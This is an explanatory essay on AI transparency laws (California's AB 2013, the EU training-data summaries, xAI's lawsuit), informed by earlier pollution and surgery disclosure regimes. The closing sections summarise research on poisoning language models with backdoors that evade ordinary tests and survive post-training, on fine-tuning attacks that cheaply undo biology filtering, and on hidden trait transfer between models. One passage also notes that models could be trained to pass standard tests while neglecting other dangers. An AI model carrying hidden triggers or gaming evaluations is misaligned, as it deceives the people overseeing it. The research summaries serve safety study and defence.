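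Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?*, surveyed factories by telephone about reductions in the waste they had reported between 1991 and 1994, and found that half of the reductions were changes in accounting. For example, a factory could start calling its recycling "in-process recovery", which it didn't have to report. But factories recycle or treat most of their waste and release only about a tenth of it, so the same share may not apply to the 46% fall in releases, and nobody seems to know how much of that fall was fake.

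The inventory also measured releases in pounds, regardless of how dangerous each chemical was. A company could lower its reported total by cutting a fairly harmless chemical that it released in large amounts, or by switching to a chemical that wasn't on the list. But companies also cut releases of more dangerous chemicals. Between 1995 and 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16%, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals.

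Disclosure probably caused some of the reductions in pollution, mostly by embarrassing executives. Newspapers and campaigners turned the reports into lists of top polluters, and companies wanted to be off the list by the following year. In 1998 the group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could look up polluters by zip code. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to start making further cuts. The early figures also strengthened the case for the 1990 Clean Air Act, so disclosure may have contributed to some of the reductions that came from regulation as well.

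All this relied on numbers that companies estimated themselves, often without measuring anything. In 2021 the investigative newsroom ProPublica noticed that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing thousands of pounds of chromium compounds a year, enough to make the area look like one of the country's worst hot spots for cancer-causing air. The figures were too high because Boeing had counted the chromium in materials it bought, although most of it ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. The company had reported such figures for four years without public outcry. EPA staff had asked about them but apparently dropped the matter when Boeing said they were accurate.

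ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% noted errors in their reports. These facilities weren't a random sample, and companies have more reason to correct a figure that makes them look bad. There is some evidence that factories' reports became more accurate, at least for lead (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014, *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*).

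### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery that showed how many patients died. The states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients had been, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that aren't in the formula.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 ordinary patients, of whom two die. Ten much sicker patients also need the operation. The surgeon expects two of them to die if they have it and four if they don't. Operating on all ten would save two lives but raise the surgeon's death rate from 2% to 3.6%. If the report card doesn't adjust for how sick these patients are, the surgeon gets a better score by turning them away.

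Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national data from Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older Americans. They studied patients at risk of needing heart surgery, not just those who had it, since turning away the sickest patients would make surgeons' results look better even if patients as a whole did worse. They found that doctors and hospitals did select their patients, and that the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the cards had made patients worse off, "at least in the short run".

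The report cards also did some good. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complicated cases. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) describes later research by Chen and Meinecke, who found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public. Keeping the scores private would therefore weaken both the incentive to avoid sick patients and the incentive to improve care.

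The journalist David Wessel argued, in a column summarised in California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*, that the cards might also drive out bad surgeons over a longer period. He also observed that most patients choose a surgeon on their regular doctor's advice or at random from their health plan's network. Any effect the cards have may therefore come from hospitals and surgeons reading them.

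### When disclosure changes what people do

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and a later book that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, and companies have to present it honestly and clearly. People then have to notice it, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it. A failure at any point makes the rule useless. Even a good disclosure competes for attention with all the others, and most people don't want to study every decision they make. Lawmakers keep passing these rules because they cost the government little and few people object to them.

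Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many disclosure rules fail, but think good design can make them work. They say the information should be simple, comparable and available when people are deciding. Companies also have to notice people's reactions and have a reason to respond. A restaurant hygiene grade meets these conditions. Diners can compare the grades of two restaurants on the same street before choosing where to eat.

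Restaurant grading was their model, and Ho and colleagues point out that all the evidence for it came from Los Angeles. This weakens the claim that well-designed disclosure improves health, but not necessarily the explanation of why people use some disclosures and ignore others. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the grades an effective example of simplification, though they later doubted the 20% figure. Neither side would expect a long technical document to change what ordinary people do.

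### Who would use AI disclosures

Frontier AI disclosures are rarely simple. A system card can run to well over a hundred pages and takes some expertise to understand. Comparing two cards is harder still because companies choose many of their own tests and thresholds. SB 53's reports are due by release day, so a business could read them before choosing a model to build a product on. But employees often use whatever model their employer has bought, and someone using an app may not know which model it runs on.

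A law could require every company to run the same tests and publish the results in the same form. That would make comparison easier, but companies might then train their models to pass those tests and neglect other dangers, much as surgeons could improve their scores without improving care. There is also no agreed unit for the risk of a catastrophe, whereas the inventory used pounds of chemicals, a crude measure but one that factories could in principle weigh.

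A bigger problem is that the people who get hurt may not be customers. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat somewhere else, but a hospital patient can't avoid a cyberattack by reading the system card of the model that carried it out, because the patient didn't choose the model.

Customers who do read the card have little reason to act on it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost each of 300 million people $1,000. The expected cost is $300 million a year for the country but only $1 for each person. A customer who values the model at $200 a year will probably keep using it, and cancelling one subscription would hardly reduce the risk.

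People living near a chemical plant are in a similar position, as they can't easily move away in response to a plant's report. To the extent that disclosure helped them, it was because journalists, campaigners and legislators put pressure on the company. AI disclosures would also have to work through readers who have time to study them and some way to act on what they learn.

Regulators, the obvious readers of disclosures, don't always act on them. The EPA had Boeing's figures for years and did little with them. Journalists and watchdog groups may be more persistent. The Midas Project, for example, filed a complaint about OpenAI. But outsiders need something definite to check. ProPublica could show that Boeing was wrong because Oregon's regulator required companies to submit the calculations behind their estimates and then checked them. Outsiders have no comparable record to check most AI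 safety tests against.

Investors and insurers have money at stake, so they may read disclosures carefully, but they care about losses to the company or to themselves. If the company doesn't have enough money to pay damages, those losses leave out much of the harm to the public. Litigants can use a published promise as evidence that a company knew about a danger and failed to take a precaution. That could make disclosure more useful than its small readership suggests, if the law gives victims someone to sue and the company can pay them.

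## Training-data summaries in California and the European Union

A record of where a model's training data came from could give outsiders something definite to check. California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to publish a summary of that record, but not the record itself. Most disputes about these laws concern how much the summary must reveal.

### What AB 2013 requires

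California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) must first post documentation about its training data online, even if the system is free. Under California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*, this must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics:

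1. their sources or owners;
2. how they serve the system's purpose;
3. how many data points they contain, for which a general range is enough;
4. what types of data points they contain;
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, without names);
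9. whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system generated.

SB 53 puts most of its duties on a few very large companies, but AB 2013 has no size threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that build their own generative tools, or materially change someone else's model, to check whether AB 2013 covers them. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, so developers have to document some models they trained before it existed. It exempts systems that only protect security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

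AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that legislative analysts expected the state to rely on its general Unfair Competition Law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty. The law doesn't define "high-level". In January, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the Attorney General hadn't issued any guidance on the subject. No enforcement action appears to have become public by early December 2026.

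### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI told Californians

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in about 250 words. According to the summary, OpenAI uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and is still doing so. Some of the data may be under copyright, and some may include personal information. The company doesn't name any datasets, websites or partners, or distinguish between a model from 2022 and one from this year.

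Anthropic's document is longer. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks it may be the best of the three but doubts that it meets the law's minimum requirements. Anthropic says it trains on text, images, human preferences and safety data, mainly from the public web and data suppliers. It gives the amount as "billions of tokens". Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's figure is probably thousands of times too low.

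Some of Anthropic's other answers contain almost no information. The company says its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset. It refers readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston couldn't find those dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, its newest public model at the time. He also ran the document through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed all of it as AI-generated, though that wouldn't matter much if the answers were good.

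Anthropic's omissions are more serious. Johnston points out that the document doesn't specifically mention the pirated book collections the company had downloaded, or its project to scan printed books in bulk. The public knows about the pirated books because of a lawsuit. A reader of the summary would learn only that the data "may include" material covered by other people's intellectual property rights.

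xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. An illustrator who wanted to know whether Grok had trained on her drawings might learn roughly what kinds of source to suspect and when xAI was collecting. She couldn't look up her own work, and AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list.

### The EU's form

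The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained each model on. Unlike California, the EU provides a form for this summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into three parts.

The first part of the EU summary identifies the company and the model, and gives the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video in the training data. The second describes the data's sources: public datasets, private datasets, websites the company scraped (copied automatically), users, synthetic data and any others. The third explains how the company respects website owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it tries to keep illegal content out. The company must publish the summary by the time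 the model goes on the EU market, and update it if further training makes it out of date.

The form requires the most detail about scraping. A company has to name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), give the dates they collected data, and describe the kinds of site they scraped. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. A company that scraped 3 million domains would have to list 300,000, which it could do in a downloadable file. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

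The EU form protects trade secrets more than AB 2013 does. A company only has to say whether it has licensed data from rights holders and whether that data is text, images or something else. It has to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. It doesn't have to reveal the exact mix of data, and it reports sizes in three very broad ranges. The top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the AI Office's choice of these ranges over the precise figures that Open Future had proposed.

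The duty to publish a summary began to apply in August 2025, but in spring 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published summaries using the form. The AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement could begin.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and better than its page for Californians. It names Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source of text. It also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic data. It says the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out.

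OpenAI's summary is still evasive in places. The form has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether a company has licensed data from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships". It also gave its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI didn't exist in 2013 and told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. 2013 may be the date of the oldest pages, but a reader can't tell.

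Where the form calls for a list of domains, OpenAI described kinds of site: academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has almost the same list in the same order. Both companies also ticked the top size range for text, images, audio and video. These answers are too similar to help anyone choose between the two companies.

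These two companies are typical. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly Cs for transparency and grades between C- and D for usefulness.

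No company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so a researcher couldn't look up its contents in the archive. Some summaries were very hard to find. In August, the lab found only one from a Chinese company, but its running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since added ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The lab graded the summaries against its own reading of the Act, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But the form explicitly requires the missing domain lists, so their omission isn't a matter of interpretation.

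The AI Office can require a company to correct its summary and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. As of early December 2026, no fine for a poor summary appears to have become public. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025. The AI Office will mainly check whether companies have filled in the form correctly, and it won't check whether they used a particular book or website.

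### One dataset under both laws

Suppose a company trains a model on 40 million posts from PatientTalk, an imaginary forum where people discuss their illnesses. What the company has to publish depends on how it got the posts.

| How the company got the posts | California's AB 2013 | The EU's form |
|---|---|---|
| It scraped them from the forum | The source or owner, in a high-level summary | The forum's domain, if it is in the top 10% by amount of content |
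| It licensed them from the forum, which held the rights | The source or owner, and the fact that it licensed the data | The fact that it has licensed some text |
| It bought them from a data broker that had no licence from the rights holders | The source or owner, and the fact that it bought the data | The dataset's name if the public already knows of it, and otherwise a general description |
| It downloaded them in a free public dataset | The source or owner | The dataset's name and a link, if it makes up more than 3% of the public text used |

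As written, California's law is stricter about private deals because it covers the sources or owners of every dataset and has no exception for trade secrets. But a company that followed OpenAI's example would mention "publicly available data" or data from partners without naming PatientTalk. The EU's form is stricter about scraping. A journalist could find PatientTalk by searching the list if the company filled in the form properly, but would find only "community sites" if it copied OpenAI and xAI.

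A patient couldn't learn from either summary whether the company had used her posts. She could learn from California's summary that the data included personal information. A doctor worried about bad medical advice would want to know how much of the training data came from amateurs on forums and how much from textbooks, but neither law clearly requires the company to disclose those proportions.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

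xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

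xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. As of 28 November, the court hadn't published a decision, Popular AI reports. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary protection, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. Until then AB 2013 remains in force.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. xAI says its secrets are its choice of datasets and how it uses them. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that the company makes this claim in two ways.

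xAI's bolder argument is that California is seizing its trade secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument about trade secrets. The more conventional argument is that the law damages the secrets too much. To decide that, a court would weigh the economic harm to xAI, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information private when it developed it.

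xAI's difficulty is that a high-level summary may not contain a secret at all. Suppose it has invented a better way to filter web pages. It could tell the public that it filters them without explaining how. Judge Bernal complained of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. California says that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

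That reply is partly persuasive. A company may have spent a lot of money finding out that an obscure archive makes its model better at chemistry, and a rival could benefit just from learning the archive's name. AB 2013 also applies to models released before California passed it, and a company can't go back and withhold those models from the state. But xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5 during this lawsuit. In it, xAI gives the dates of its crawling and says that it trains on users' conversations with Grok. xAI evidently doesn't think that disclosing this much would ruin it, although it left out the names of websites.

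**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How hard it is to defend a disclosure law depends on the test that a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a law that closely fits it. Few laws survive this.
- Under the *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
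- Under the *Zauderer* test, the easiest for the state, it can generally require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the burden isn't undue.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Bernal's reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and he applied *Central Hudson*. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information.

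But Bernal also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI has focused its appeal on this weakness. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) describes xAI's argument that California had put forward no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that the lower court accepted this wasn't enough. California answered that telling consumers facts about competing products is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

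Some free-speech advocates side with California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that courts should be less strict with laws that increase the flow of accurate information about products.

A law can be unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it requires. PPC Land reports that xAI asked whether it could name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list "state and federal court websites" and the "Library of Congress". Bernal answered that "high-level summary" may be unclear by itself, but that the law follows it with a precise list of topics. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

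xAI's question is a good one all the same, and California hasn't publicly answered it. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, since the law says that the twelve topics aren't a complete list.

Requiring less detail in the summaries makes it easier for California to show that its law doesn't destroy trade secrets. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's claim would be much weaker if the state accepted summaries like OpenAI's. But if 250 vague words are enough, it is harder for the state to argue that the law directly advances a substantial interest. The companies' vague summaries could also be used as evidence that disclosure doesn't work.

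### Would a court treat safety reports differently?

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI would affect far more than training data. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require companies to publish information they might prefer to withhold. A recent climate-reporting decision gives some idea of how the Ninth Circuit might view these laws.

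Business groups challenged two California climate laws under the First Amendment, and the US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block the laws in *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly disagreed. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can make companies disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy but, for now, not other indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk.

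The outcome fits better with a distinction between what a company can measure about itself and what it has to estimate or predict than with a rule that states may demand facts but not opinions about risk. That rule explains part of the result, since a company can work out its own emissions from fuel and electricity bills, whereas a report on financial risk requires it to judge an uncertain future. But indirect emissions, such as those of a company's suppliers, are also facts, and the company would often have to estimate them because they come from other businesses.

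AB 2013 looks fairly safe under that distinction, because a developer knows, or should know, which websites it scraped and which datasets it bought. SB 53 is more exposed because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which are highly uncertain predictions. Still, a court might decide that preventing mass deaths justifies more compelled disclosure than informing investors does. Hattingh expected SB 53 to survive trade-secret challenges better than AB 2013 for similar reasons, and because it lets companies redact their secrets, but he wrote before the climate ruling.

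If the court extended the climate ruling in this way, California could make a company tell the public where it got its data but might not be able to make it publish its own view of how dangerous the model is. That would be a strange result, since the company's view of the danger is far more useful for safety. A requirement to show a safety case only to a regulator might be easier to defend, because the company wouldn't have to tell the public anything.

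### What the summaries could do for the public

Supporters cite many uses for training-data information. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief from two AI policy groups and several researchers, who say that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and benchmark contamination. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, which inflates its score. Hattingh adds that knowing the sources could help researchers judge the danger of data poisoning, in which someone plants material online to make a model misbehave.

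These are good reasons to want the information, but the summaries' usefulness depends on how much of it they contain. To find contamination, a researcher needs to know whether particular test questions were in the data, which can't be determined from a description like "publicly available information". That description doesn't help with poisoning either, because an attacker would need to have planted something on a particular site, and the description doesn't identify any sites.

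The disclosures also do only a little for privacy. Both laws require companies to reveal something about the personal data or user conversations they train on. This has some value, especially for people who didn't know that a company might train on their chats and can now opt out. But someone whose medical history is on a scraped website learns nothing about her own case. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

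A hospital in Portugal could use a summary to help assess a model's bias by checking whether the training data included much Portuguese text. But OpenAI and xAI both described their data as multilingual, using the same phrases, "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, so the hospital would do better to test the model.

The summaries may not reveal unlawful training data. A proposed class action accuses xAI of letting Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including child sexual abuse material, and then training the chatbot on those images, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has ruled on the allegations. AB 2013 doesn't include a question about illegal material, but the EU's form does. xAI answered that it uses filtering, keyword rules and classifiers "designed to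 avoid or remove" content that may be illegal. If the allegations are true, that answer wouldn't have alerted readers to such images in the training data.

Even a vague summary has some use. If a company publishes a false one, regulators and litigants can use a definite statement against it. Preparing the summary might also make a company find out what is in its own data, though Johnston doubts that it had this effect at Anthropic. The EU summaries also improved a great deal between the spring, when several leading companies had published nothing, and September. The prospect of a large fine seems to have prompted this improvement, after a year in which the legal duty was not enforced.

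Critics say the summaries are too vague to be useful, companies say they reveal too much, and both can be right. A list of the 300,000 largest websites in a model's training data would help journalists and copyright owners, but there is no obvious way to write one that wouldn't also help competitors.

Developers could give a regulator the full record in confidence and publish a shorter version. Hattingh thinks disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest. The regulator could also check whether the public version is accurate, which nobody outside the companies can easily do now. But a regulator wouldn't recognise a novelist's book or a patient's forum as quickly as the novelist or the patient would, and the EPA's inaction over Boeing is a warning against relying on one regulator.

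CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) answers the companies more bluntly, arguing that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. This is a fair moral point, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because xAI's selection of pages could be a secret that gives it an advantage even if every page it scraped is public.

### Copyright owners and safety

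The EU's rule is largely for copyright owners. The Act names them when it explains the purpose of the summaries, and one of the three sections on data processing is about respecting opt-outs from data mining. The Commission also lists privacy, non-discrimination, scientific research and fair competition as reasons for the rule. Researchers might use the summaries to study "potential risks and harms", but catastrophic risk isn't among the Commission's main aims.

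AB 2013 has a broader purpose. Only two of its twelve topics are directly about intellectual property or licences, but none is directly about dangerous capabilities. Johnston complains that the law requires details such as the date when a developer first used a dataset, but not whether the data contained information about biological weapons or questions from the tests companies use to evaluate their models. The law does require developers to say whether they cleaned the data and why, which could cover removing dangerous biological information. OpenAI answered that it processes its data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models".

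Other bills address copyright more openly. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced, would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them the list of materials or notice it required. They could have claimed $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel told California lawmakers not to require developers to disclose whether a copyright holder's work is in their data.

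A bill like this would probably produce better information than AB 2013 has, because copyright owners know what to look for and would have money at stake. Lawsuits have already revealed more than either summary law about which pirated books companies downloaded. But the bill would mostly produce information about who deserves payment. A company could license every book and website in its dataset and still train a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

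A summary for safety purposes would need to answer different questions. These might include how much detailed virology the data contained, what the developer removed and how well the filter worked, whether test questions had leaked in, and which sources outsiders could have edited. Some answers would have to be confidential, since a public list of the easiest sources to poison would help attackers. The answers would also be useful only if training data predicts a model's behaviour well enough for an inspector to act on it. Researchers have started to test this by deliberately poisoning and filtering training data.

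## Experiments on what training data reveals about a model's safety

Experiments since 2025 suggest that training data is a fairly good guide to what a model knows but a much worse guide to how it will behave.

### A few hundred documents among millions

Data poisoning is most worrying when the planted text creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

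*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as models grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, perhaps 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for data science), trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

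The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, about one six-hundredth of the 0.1% that an attacker supposedly needed.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They didn't test whether the behaviour would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Two follow-ups did, with different results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a hidden behaviour survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and suggests that larger models may retain such behaviour better. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational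 Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over another. After post-training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and their larger ones less than 15%.

The two teams planted different behaviours, so both results could be right. The backdoor that survived also came from a dataset that was 0.1% poisoned, a far larger share than 250 documents would make up in a large model's data. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents could make a finished frontier model dangerous, but they show that an ordinary test would reveal little. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, and almost never showed the hidden behaviour without the trigger.

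A public summary wouldn't reveal much either. Graf and colleagues estimated that outsiders adding text to other people's web pages could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a typical web-based dataset, roughly twice Wikipedia's share. A reader who sees Common Crawl named in a summary therefore learns that outsiders could have edited some of the data, which is true of nearly every large language model.

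The full record would contain the poisoned documents, but an inspector who didn't know what to look for would have little chance of finding them. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the 2025 study trained on about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned.

The record becomes much more useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. Investigators could search the data for the trigger, find the pages it came from, and work out which other models had trained on them. Food companies keep supplier records for a similar reason. The records don't prevent contamination, but companies can use them to identify what to recall.

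### Removing dangerous biology

Provenance looks more promising for dangerous knowledge, because a model has to learn detailed facts from somewhere. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from the training data would keep a model ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

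A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents for the main stage of training. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. A milder one used a small AI classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The bigger drawback was probably the lost text, since the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little and must have discarded a lot of ordinary biology.

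They then tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

A developer can get similar scores by training a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a subject, but fine-tuning, meaning further training, on that subject undoes suppression more easily than filtering. Earlier safeguards of this kind usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression method that the researchers used for comparison, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

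This is the best evidence that provenance could help a safety reviewer. Two models may do equally badly on a biology exam, one because it never learned the material and the other because it learned it and was then trained not to show it. With a record of the training data, the reviewer could tell them apart. The difference matters a great deal for a safety case that rests on a model's inability to do harm. A reviewer could also find out by fine-tuning the model, but that requires access to its weights.

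The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a person or search tool put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that the suppression method helped with this, but no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

Ten thousand steps also offers limited protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models. The filter worked better on larger models, but fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, and this fine-tuning cost only about $80 even for the largest model.

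Those prices assume that the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may be the real obstacle, and point out that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. This would deter a lone amateur, but a well-funded group could afford both the data and the computing, at least if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and change it.

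A model's safety also depends on how the developer trains on the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. A billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to regain the knowledge as it did after filtering alone. A list of the filtered data wouldn't show that difference, and it could make the safer model look worse if it included medical text that the developer had used only for suppression.

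Inspectors also can't yet infer a model's level of risk from a record of its training data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that research hasn't established which training content leads to which abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which favours removing individual words instead of whole documents, warns that filtering shouldn't be the only safeguard.

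O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, while a tendency can come from almost any data. In some experiments, it came from data in which nobody could find anything wrong.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Companies often train one model (the "student") on text that another model (the "teacher") has written. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that the student can pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to them. The full study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

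In the simplest experiment, the researchers told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been given the instruction had no such effect.

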